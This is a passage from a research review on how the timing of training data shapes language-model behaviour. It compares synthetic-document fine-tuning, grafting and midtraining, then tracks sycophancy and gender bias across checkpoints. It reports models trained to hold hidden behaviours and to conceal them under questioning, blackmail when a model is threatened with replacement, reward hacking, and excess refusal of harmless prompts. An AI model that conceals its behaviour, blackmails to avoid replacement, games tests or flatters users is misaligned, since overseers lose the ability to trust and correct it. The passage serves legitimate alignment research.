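Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also store it efficiently, by giving short codes to probable sequences. Ji and colleagues imagine a model of limited size that has to compress a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. The probability of a sequence in the combined data is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

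p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Ji and colleagues then prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that adding a little of D₃ worsens compression of the alignment data much faster than compression of the pretraining data. The ratio between the two rates is on the order of |D₁| / |D₂|, or about 1,000 for a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

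In the first of two experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models and collected responses from each one. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's responses. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. They conclude that models move back towards their original behaviour more easily than they move away from it.

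The other experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more of the safe examples were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. These checkpoints are useful to compare because they come from one pretraining run.

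The theory predicts little about timing, because it treats all the data as if the model had learned it together. Under the theory, alignment data is fragile because there is so little of it, and the same small dataset would be just as fragile at the start of pretraining. The theory also can't explain why Lu and colleagues got different results from training on the same two blocks of text in opposite orders.

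The experiments have other possible explanations. Loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, so the earlier checkpoints' responses may have been easier to predict. A model that becomes unsafe after training on unsafe answers may just have learned from them. It is harder to explain why the models with the most safe training ended up the least safe, but this doesn't show that they were returning to their pretrained behaviour. A better test would be to fine-tune the models on neutral data and check whether they moved towards the original model.

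The harmless fine-tuning in the 6.9B study was close to this test, and the assistants generally kept their post-trained behaviour. Further training therefore does not always make a model revert to its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

### Different measurements favour different timings

These results conflict less once we separate them by what the researchers measured.

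| Source | Measurement | Timing that did best | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Personal information, right after training | From the start | Separate run against branches |
| Feng and colleagues | Loss on music right after post-training, equal amounts of music | All in post-training | Separate runs |
| Feng and colleagues | Loss on music after chemistry fine-tuning, equal amounts of music | Divided between stages | Separate runs |
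| Sam and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics fine-tuning, ordinary sampling | After about 20% of pretraining | Includes separate runs |
| Baek and colleagues | Loss on music after fine-tuning on it, small dataset | Last tenth of pretraining | Branch against separate runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss on Python after fine-tuning on it | Early | Matched until code begins |

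If the amount of data is fixed and researchers test the model right after training, concentrating the data at the end tends to work best, because no later training has weakened its effect. If the data's share of the training mix is fixed instead, starting earlier means the model sees more of it, which probably explains much of the advantage that Korbak and colleagues found.

Spreading some of the data through pretraining can help its effects survive unrelated fine-tuning, even when it makes the immediate result worse. The evidence for this is much better for skills than for dispositions. In the 6.9B study, the effects of documents added at the end persisted through post-training about as well as those of documents added throughout.

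The pattern is different for response to post-training, where the safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment helped only when it came last. This need not contradict the results on music. Feng and colleagues mixed music throughout pretraining and then usually post-trained the model on more of it, whereas Lu and colleagues used one block of safety text followed by a block of web text. Perhaps early learning lasts only if later data keeps reinforcing it. Researchers could test this by mixing music into only the first half of pretraining and leaving everything else unchanged.

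Early data can probably have a latent effect on dispositions, as it can on skills, but the particular timings are less likely to carry over. In a translation experiment, Baek and colleagues found that the benefit of early exposure rose from about 2% to 5% as they reduced Japanese text from 10% to 0.1% of the ordinary pretraining mix. Early exposure therefore seems to help most with material the model would otherwise rarely see. Ordinary web text already contains many examples of people refusing requests, telling lies and describing AI systems, so adding more of them early may help less than adding music notation did.

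Losing a disposition may also differ from forgetting a subject. A model that has forgotten chemistry predicts chemistry text badly, but a model that stops refusing may still be able to refuse. A small shift in the probabilities of two responses it has already learned can change its behavior, and might barely affect the average loss on a large body of text.

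## Training the same documents in before and after post-training

The timing experiments so far have mostly moved data around within pretraining and midtraining. Many researchers who work with synthetic documents instead add them after post-training, largely to save work. To measure a change to midtraining properly, they would have to repeat all of post-training for every new version of the documents and for a control, whereas training the documents into a finished assistant takes a single run.

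This shortcut, usually called synthetic document fine-tuning, is common. Apollo Research says in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that it has used the technique a good deal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the assistant version of Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) as compatible with good behaviour. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the Google DeepMind team that worked on Gemini calls its document training "midtraining", although its first model had already been through SFT. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) concedes that the technique is not pretraining but argues that it can approximate the effect of adding the same data during pretraining. Its evidence is a few cases in which released models seem to have picked up behaviour from text about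 AI in their pretraining data. Those cases had no control, so they can't show how good the approximation is.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* by training models on the same documents before and after post-training.

### Adding one update to another

Nutter and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to imitate midtraining, which they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the weights of the finished assistant:

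post-trained weights + document update = base weights + document update + post-training update

The right-hand side lists the changes in the order in which a real midtraining run would make them. The equation is true by definition, because the post-trained weights are just the base weights plus whatever post-training changed. The assumption is that post-training would have made the same changes to a model that had already seen the documents. Let B be the base weights, D the document update, and P(θ) the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights θ. Then

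midtrained model = B + D + P(B + D)

grafted model = B + D + P(B)

The two are close if P(B + D) is close to P(B). This is plausible when post-training has little to do with the documents, but much less so when it acts on the behaviour they teach. Suppose the documents teach a model to cheat on coding tasks, and RL then penalises cheating. A midtrained model would cheat during RL and learn to stop. The post-training update in a graft comes from a model that cheated less to begin with, so it may contain little to counteract the documents. Nutter and colleagues mention this kind of suppression as a likely limit of their method.

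Grafting is also poorly suited to finding latent effects, because post-training never acts on the grafted model.

### Side effects in Qwen and Llama

The main experiment used four sets of documents from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. Each set has about 40,000 documents (13 to 14 million tokens) about PRISM-4, an invented AI system from an invented company, Nexus Research. Depending on the set, PRISM-4 puts animal welfare ahead of the user's goals, gives only praise to users who say they do safety research at Anthropic, passes off hard-coded answers as working programs, or subtly promotes itself.

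Nutter and colleagues trained the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on each set. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small update that is added to them. This update is easy to move to another checkpoint. They then compared the grafted models with models trained on the documents after post-training.

The researchers measured belief by asking each model whether something was real, in seven wordings, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. The questions covered PRISM-4, Nexus Research, real things such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as Harry Potter, and names the researchers had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

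To measure the consistency of preferences, they had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a utility μ to each item:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Decisiveness" is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, so it is 0 for a model with no preferences and 1 for a model that always ranks the items the same way. To measure how strongly each model expressed the trained behaviour, they gave it 200 requests likely to elicit it and had another model answer six yes-or-no questions about each response.

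The table gives averages over the four sets of documents, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Qwen, original | Qwen, direct | Qwen, grafted | Llama, original | Llama, direct | Llama, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that PRISM-4 and its maker are real | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Belief that made-up entities are real | 5.5 | 58.9 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 70.9 | 29.3 |
| Belief that famous fictional entities are real | 8.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 8.1 | 43.2 | 14.2 |
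| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Average capability | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Expression of the trained behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Both methods taught the models that PRISM-4 exists. Direct training also made them far more credulous about things unrelated to the documents, an effect Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. On average, the directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the original. Grafting also preserved more of the models' decisiveness. Capability fell somewhat with both methods, by similar amounts.

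The belief scores probably exaggerate the drift for famous fiction. In most of the wordings, the two answers together typically had less than 5% of the probability, so the score compared two replies that the model was unlikely to give. The researchers therefore also sampled replies and had another model judge them. By that test, the directly trained Llama models treated fictional entities as real 18% of the time and the grafted ones 2%, a much smaller gap than in the table. For made-up entities, the rates were 65% and 5%. However, the judge could classify only about a third of the directly trained models' replies about these entities, and counting each unclear reply as half a "yes" reduces the difference from 60 points to 25. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size depends a lot on the method.

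Some of the drift also comes from how researchers present the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* took the common precaution of starting every document with a tag that the model reads but does not learn to produce. With this tag, belief in made-up entities fell from 59% to 28% in the directly trained Qwen models and from 23% to 10% in the grafted ones. The tag also weakened expression of the trained behaviour, by 13 points in the directly trained models and 10 points in the grafted ones.

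The side effects were milder in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Direct training raised belief in made-up entities from 6% to 15%, and grafting raised it to 14%. Decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 56.8 with direct training and to 63.4 with grafting. The documents also had less of their intended effect on this model, perhaps because the researchers had not tuned the training settings for it. They tested only one behaviour in one run. These results don't establish that larger models tolerate late document training better.

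### Weaker behaviour in the grafted models

Before any further training, the grafted Llama models scored 32.1 points lower than the directly trained ones on expression of the trained behaviour. Grafting raised the score above the original model's by only about a third as much as direct training did. An update that changes a model less will tend to damage it less, regardless of where it was learned, so some of the grafted Llama models' better coherence may come from the update being weaker. This is less of a concern in Qwen, where the difference was 7.3 points.

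Another experiment deals with the problem by matching the strength of the two methods. Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false claims, for example that Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre sprint at the 2024 Olympics. Direct training worked better, so they used checkpoints from a quarter to three-eighths of the way through that run, where the model accepted the claim about as often as the grafted model did.

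| Measure | Original | Direct, matched | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claims | 9.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Average capability | 78.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Gap in belief between real and made-up entities | 87.3 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

The directly trained model was still much more damaged, so a weaker intervention can't explain grafting's advantage for factual claims in this model. There is no such matched comparison for the four behaviours.

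AuditBench has a second training stage, which teaches the models to hide their behaviour when someone questions them about it. One version of this stage uses KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and the other uses SFT. For Llama, the comparison depends a lot on this second stage.

| Llama-3.3-70B | After the documents | After KTO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
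| Expression, direct | 74.6 | 63.9 | 79.8 |
| Expression, grafted | 42.5 | 61.8 | 75.5 |
| Decisiveness, direct | 41.6 | 48.2 | 52.6 |
| Decisiveness, grafted | 73.3 | 60.0 | 44.8 |

Both versions include at least a thousand demonstrations of the behaviour, which probably explains why the grafted models caught up. The SFT version also left the grafted models less decisive than the directly trained ones, reversing their earlier lead. In Qwen, the same stage brought the results of the two methods close together and reduced the directly trained models' belief in made-up entities to 14%. Later fine-tuning can therefore remove the coherence that grafting preserves, and it can also repair much of the damage from direct training.

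### Comparison with a model that was actually midtrained

These results don't show what midtraining on the documents would have done. To find out, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the animal welfare documents, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text, and then instruction-tuned it on 200,000 examples. They trained a control the same way, but replaced each document with web text of the same length. These two models are branches in the strict sense. For direct training, they trained the instruction-tuned control on the documents. For the graft, they took both models' weights from before instruction tuning, subtracted the control's from those of the model midtrained on the documents, and added the difference to the instruction-tuned control.

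| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of concern for animals | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Decisiveness | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 31.8 |

Real midtraining had almost no side effects. Belief in made-up entities rose 5 points over the control, and the other scores stayed close to the control's or improved. Direct training left the model almost unable to do school mathematics and made it refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts. The grafted model was closer to the midtrained model on all these measures, though it still refused harmless prompts over four times as often as that model did.

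Both approximations gave more than twice the true effect of midtraining on the behaviour itself. Midtraining raised expression by 17 points, direct training by 37 and grafting by 44. The midtrained model was trained on 200,000 examples of other material after the documents, which may have weakened their effect, whereas the other two models received the document update last.

The learning rate also caused much of the collapse in mathematics. With direct training at a fifth of the main rate, the model scored 87 on GSM8K, above the control, and 56.7 on expression, closer to the midtrained model's score than the main run's score was. Nutter and colleagues describe the weaker expression as a drawback, but it is an improvement for someone trying to imitate midtraining. They report only these two measures for the lower rates, so it is unclear whether the other side effects also shrank.

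Here too, the methods differed in more than timing. The midtrained model and the graft learned from documents mixed with web text, whereas direct training used the documents alone. The previous experiments give a cleaner comparison in this respect because both methods used the same data.

### When post-training acts on the same behaviour

The assumption behind grafting fails in a test on a 120-billion-parameter model. A team that included Tice had midtrained the model on documents about a constitution, then put the midtrained model and a control through SFT and RL. Nutter and colleagues added the update from midtraining on the documents to the post-trained control and measured how often each model resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. The figures from before SFT come from the original team.

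| Stage | Control | Midtrained | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | – |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Post-training undid most of the documents' effect in the midtrained model. With 400 samples per model, the remaining gap after SFT could be due to chance, but the gap after RL is too large for that. The grafted model hardly ever blackmailed anyone because its document update had not been through post-training. Nutter and colleagues present grafting as a way to recover the benefit of midtraining, and it may well be. But it poorly predicts the effect of midtraining itself. The graft implies a reduction of about 45 points after RL, while the actual reduction was 12.5. Researchers often most want to know whether the effect of midtraining data persists through post-training, and they can't learn that from a graft.

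The updates also combined poorly when the data consisted of conversations. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on bad medical or financial advice to produce emergent misalignment. When they trained the finished assistant directly, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects 15% to 17% of the time. When they trained the base model and grafted its update onto the assistant, the rate was almost zero. Multiplying the update by 2.5 or 3 raised the rate to 12% to 16%, so the base model had learned the same behavior.

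### Updates from successive Olmo 3 checkpoints

If document training does less damage before post-training, it would help to know which part of post-training makes the difference. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is useful for studying this because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. Its post-training has two branches that start from the same midtrained checkpoint. One produces an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the other produces a reasoning model (Think).

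Nutter and colleagues trained on the animal welfare documents starting separately from the midtrained checkpoint, the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, and the final checkpoint of each branch. They then added the update from each run to every checkpoint of its branch. The table gives the results at the final checkpoints.

| Final checkpoint | Measure | No documents | Update learned before post-training | Updates learned after SFT or later |
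|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Decisiveness | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Instruct | Gap between real and made-up entities | 72.1 | 69.5 | 41.8–48.7 |
| Think | Decisiveness | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0–21.6 |
| Think | Gap between real and made-up entities | 34.8 | 32.0 | 18.1–20.3 |

Only the update learned before post-training preserved coherence, and it did so at every checkpoint. SFT seems to make the difference, since updates learned after it substantially damaged coherence whether or not the model had also gone through DPO and RL.

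Moving an update to a different checkpoint is evidently not enough to make it harmless. The updates learned after SFT and DPO were also moved to the final checkpoint from an earlier one, and they still did a lot of damage. This is evidence against the objection that a grafted update might do less damage simply because it no longer fits the checkpoint. However, the midtrained checkpoint is further from the final one, so the mismatch may be greater.

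A serious alternative explanation is that the early update was a weaker intervention. On the final Instruct checkpoint, belief in PRISM-4 and its maker was 48% with the early update and 93% with the update learned at that checkpoint, compared with 24% for the original. When the model answered in its own words, the figures were 0% and 90%. Expression of the behaviour was also lower with the early update, at 42.4 compared with 57.0. The Think branch is somewhat better evidence because expression was nearly equal (51.0 and 55.1), but belief still differed greatly when the model answered in its own words (10% and 100%).

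On the Instruct checkpoint, direct training raised belief in famous fictional entities from 5% to 40% when the researchers compared probabilities, but in the model's free answers it was 2% both before and after training. For this model, the increase may therefore have little effect on what a user would see.

### Late fine-tuning as a stand-in for midtraining

Training on the same documents has different side effects before and after instruction tuning. This is reasonably well supported, since it holds for several models and for both facts and behaviours, and the matched comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation in one model. Nutter and colleagues suggest that training on the documents after post-training interferes with what the model learned in post-training. A pretrained model has not yet learned when to refuse or how to answer consistently as an assistant, so the documents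 can't disturb those habits, and later instruction tuning can build them as usual.

Late fine-tuning is therefore an imperfect substitute for a midtraining branch. If a finished assistant becomes less honest after training on documents about a dishonest AI, the content may have caused the change, or the model may have become less coherent in general. Comparing it with a second assistant trained on the same amount of neutral text would help separate these explanations. The comparison would also show whether reality drift comes from training on any documents or from training on documents that present invented companies as real.

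This also affects some of the results on written principles, because Li and colleagues trained their email agents on documents after instruction tuning. They then trained the agents on demonstrations, and the AuditBench results suggest that such fine-tuning can repair some of the damage. Li and colleagues' comparisons still show that the documents helped in that order of training, but they are weaker evidence of what the same documents would do in midtraining.

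The usual size of the error is still unknown. The full comparison with a midtrained model covers one behaviour in one 14-billion-parameter model, with two training seeds. The instruction tuning was also light, at about 220 million tokens and no RL. The resulting assistant scored only 17.6 on decisiveness, compared with 65.3 for the released Qwen3-14B, so it had little coherence to lose in late training. Heavier post-training might widen the difference in side effects. It might also erase more of what the documents taught the midtrained model, in which case the shortcut would overestimate their effect even more.

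## Following sycophancy and gender bias across checkpoints without changing the data

All the experiments described so far changed the text a model trained on. Researchers can also leave the data alone and test checkpoints that developers have already released, which takes far less compute. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints in about 390 GPU-hours, roughly 2% of what Tice and colleagues needed to train one 6.9B model.

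Testing successive checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed, but not why. In the earlier notation, it compares F(M(t)) with F(M(t−1)), two points in the same run, whereas branching compares F(M(t)) with F(M′(t)). Suppose a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% between two checkpoints, just as instruction-style text enters the data. If a branch without that text still reaches 55%, the text explains only 5 of the 40 points, even though the timing made it look like the cause. Data, training objective and amount of training often change together at the start of a new stage, and Huang and Cai write that they "localize changes without isolating a causal ingredient".

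### Measuring sycophancy with planted answers

Sycophancy, as Huang and Cai measure it, means changing an answer to suit a user's opinion or pushback when the user has offered no new evidence. Their test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer, and run each account with both verdicts. The user then states an opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The two main measures, averaged over both planted verdicts, are

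capitulation = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

deference = ½ [P("wrong" | user says "wrong") − P("wrong" | user says "acceptable")]

The neutral remark is an important control because early checkpoints often abandon a planted verdict even without pushback. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

### When the average changed

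In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 24 to 59 points in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction-style data entered the mix. The published figures imply that the model changed its verdict after the user disagreed about 70% of the time before midtraining and 91% at step 2,000, while changes after a neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. Capitulation is the difference between these two rates, so about two fifths of its rise came from the model changing its verdict less often after a neutral remark.

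The model's deference to an opinion in a single message, with no earlier answer to defend, hardly changed. So the model may have learned how a conversation works more than it learned to trust users. The rise also appears only when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels mark the turns, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the model's own chat format.

The timing differed in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B deferred and capitulated from its first available checkpoint, with no clear trend over the next 52. Sycophancy in Apertus v1 8B stayed fairly low through pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT. Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. Preference training can't be the original source of sycophancy in models that were sycophantic before it, though it may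 still have altered that sycophancy.

### A stable average can hide a changing pattern

Two checkpoints can have the same average and still yield on different questions. In this invented example, the figures show how much a user's disagreement raises the chance of a changed verdict, in percentage points:

| Account | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 85 |
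| B | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| E | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The correlation across accounts is 0 between the first two checkpoints and 0.99 between the last two, so the pattern settled only after the first checkpoint. The averages alone don't show this change.

Huang and Cai made this comparison for every pair among 85 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A plain correlation could be high just because both checkpoints have uncertain verdicts on the same accounts and change them whatever the user says. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation after removing what could be predicted from the two models' answers without pressure, which leaves the pattern specific to pressure.

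They also measured how well one checkpoint's pattern predicts another's:

I = 1 − (error using answers without pressure and the pattern) / (error using answers without pressure alone)

The errors are squared errors on accounts held out of the fitting. A value of 0 means the earlier pattern does not reduce the remaining error, and 1 means it removes all of it.

### When the pattern settles

For most of Olmo 3's pretraining, neighbouring checkpoints had little of the pattern in common. In the pretraining of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the median value of I between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.01 to 0.13, compared with 0.65 to 0.99 within the post-training of the OLMo and Tülu 3 models. Some of this difference may arise because pretraining checkpoints can be many billions of tokens apart.

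A pattern did form late in Olmo 3's midtraining: the checkpoint at step 45,000 predicted the last one, at step 47,684, with I = 0.90. But that last checkpoint predicted the first checkpoint of the next stage, which trains on longer texts, with I = only 0.09. The base model's pattern formed mainly during this long-text stage, and post-training then replaced most of it. The table shows how well earlier checkpoints predict the released model's pattern of giving in to a stated opinion. A sibling is another model that developers made from the same base.

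| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Models trained from the same base can differ a lot on a single account. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

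These figures exclude anything predictable from answers given without pressure. At some pretraining checkpoints, those answers alone explained 30% to 45% of the variation in the final pattern, so the base model still matters. A released model seems to partly inherit from it which questions it is unsure about, while the additional effect of pressure mostly develops later.

There are exceptions. K2-Horizon's pattern was fairly stable during midtraining but predicted little of the released model's pattern. Five versions of Olmo 3 7B went straight from the base to RL, without SFT or DPO, and kept much more of the base's pattern. On a measure that covers all the kinds of pressure, *I* ranged from 0.33 to 0.94, though it was lower in the chat format. This suggests that SFT and DPO cause most of the change in the pattern, but these versions may also have kept it because RL changed them less overall.

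Siblings are branches in a loose sense because they share a base checkpoint, so post-training as a whole must have caused their different patterns. But they differ in data, methods and amount of training, and the comparison can't show which of these was responsible. It also can't rule out chance, because nobody repeated the same post-training with another random seed to see whether the same pattern appeared again.

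### Different tests give different dates

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Their results for Olmo 3 7B, in percent, show how much the date depends on the test:

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
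| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The first score was highest before post-training, the second rose most during RL, and the third rose by 31 points at SFT. The answer to "When did Olmo 3 become sycophantic?" therefore depends on which score is used.

Across all three model families, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role. This is reasonable as a claim about timing, but the preference data could have had an effect even where the average didn't change, since some pairs may have encouraged agreement while others discouraged it. The researchers also scored the training datasets by how strongly they activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy, and the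 four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data. They acknowledge that these scores don't establish causes.

Whether a model changes its answer depends on both the user's influence and the model's initial confidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by measuring the log-odds of the model's own answer over the user's suggested one, before and after the suggestion. If a suggestion lowers these log-odds by 2, a model that started at 1 changes its answer and a model that started at 3 does not, although the suggestion influenced them equally.

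The experiment covered 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. When an objection offered no alternative answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base did. So deference seems to come from pretraining and this kind of capitulation from post-training, at least in these models. They did not include Olmo 3, in which some capitulation to such objections appeared during midtraining.

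### Gender bias before and after post-training

Researchers had seen gender bias fluctuate during training some years earlier. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) tracked how BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, filled the blank in sentences like "___ is a nurse" over the course of training. For each of 923 professions, the study divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In the second half of RoBERTa's training, long after its loss had levelled off, the ratio's standard deviation was still 21% to 95% of its mean, depending on the profession. Bias by profession was only moderately correlated between BERT models trained with different seeds, at about 0.6.

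In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied what happens to gender bias after pretraining. They prompted four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to write short stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't state the person's gender, another model inferred it from the story.

| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to base | 95% interval | Share of women if the base share were 50% |
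|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| RL | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

All three checkpoints wrote about women more often than the base model did, and most of the change had already happened by SFT. Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase through all the stages, but the intervals overlap so much that the later increases are uncertain. The first increase may come partly from the prompt, because the base model received the opening of a story to continue, while the other checkpoints received an instruction to write one. Giving the SFT model the base model's prompt would be an easy check.

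The occupational stereotypes remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. Similarly, a general push towards "she" in the Pythia experiment could have left the link between occupation and gender intact. However, the statistical model behind the odds ratios assumes that each stage shifts every occupation by the same factor, so it describes the average well but can't detect a change in the pattern across occupations.

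When the prompt did state the gender, post-training changed how the stories about women and men differed. The table, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, gives the average for women minus the average for men in standard deviations. "Regard" means how favourably a text portrays someone's social standing.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content | +0.23 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
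| Positive sentiment | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Regard | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |

The base model's stories about women were more varied than its stories about men, and SFT reversed this, mainly by making the stories about men more varied. Sentiment fell for both genders, but less for women. DPO and RL then changed these two gaps very little. The gap in regard differed significantly from the base model's only at the DPO stage.

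Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the SFT data. Words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, a surplus they consider too small to explain the shift, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. But they examined only the Instruct model's own SFT dataset. According to Huang and Cai, the Instruct model's SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the change since the base model also includes the effect of the Think data. The word lists also left out personal names, which can indicate a character's gender in a story.

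### Branches that would test each change

To turn these dates into causal findings, researchers would need to restart training just before each change and alter the data they suspect.

| Observed change | Where to branch | What to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation rises early in Olmo 3 7B's midtraining | End of the first pretraining stage | Replace the instruction-style text with other midtraining text |
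| Olmo 3 7B's pattern changes after midtraining | End of midtraining | Continue with midtraining text instead of long texts |
| Capitulation rises at SFT in Apertus v1 8B | Base model | Replace examples in which the assistant gives way to the user |
| Tülu 3 8B's final pattern emerges during DPO | SFT checkpoint | Replace preference pairs that favour agreement with the user |
| Olmo 3 7B writes about women more often after SFT | Base model and Think SFT checkpoint | Balance names, pronouns and other gendered words in the SFT data |

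The first experiment should take little compute, because 2,000 steps of Olmo 3's midtraining cover only about 4 billion tokens. An additional branch could use the instruction-style text rewritten as ordinary prose, with the same content. If capitulation did not rise in that branch, the conversational format would be the likely cause of any rise seen with the original text.

The Tülu 3 experiment should begin by repeating DPO with the original pairs in a different order. If the models from the repeated runs give in on different accounts, the exact pattern depends partly on chance, and no particular set of preference pairs will fully explain it. Changing the pairs could still show what determines the average across runs.

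Testing the Think SFT checkpoint would show which of the two rounds of SFT changed the gender bias. Researchers could then repeat that round with balanced data, as the pronoun experiments did for pretraining. If the model still wrote about women more than twice as often relative to men, gendered words in the SFT data could not be the main cause.

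## Noise, choice of checkpoint, learning rate and dose as rival explanations

Even in a careful branching experiment, the branches may differ for reasons other than the data. Training is noisy, so two branches with the same data also end up slightly different. Later branches also usually have a lower learning rate and a smaller relative dose than earlier ones, and either could make a disposition seem to have become harder to change.

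### Noise between identical runs

Noise from distributed hardware can be substantial. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated training three times on the original text, the standard deviation of accuracy on their multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

Noise of this size can't explain the 41.5-point drop on SciQ. The result from a second method of searching for relevant documents is less certain. Replacing the documents it found lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU questions only from 89.8% to 86.0%. With three runs per condition and standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.8, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −10 to +3 points, so this comparison doesn't establish an effect, though there may well have been one.

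The calculation is simpler when every altered run has a control with the same seed, because researchers can subtract one from the other and work with the differences:

interval = mean difference ± t × s / √n

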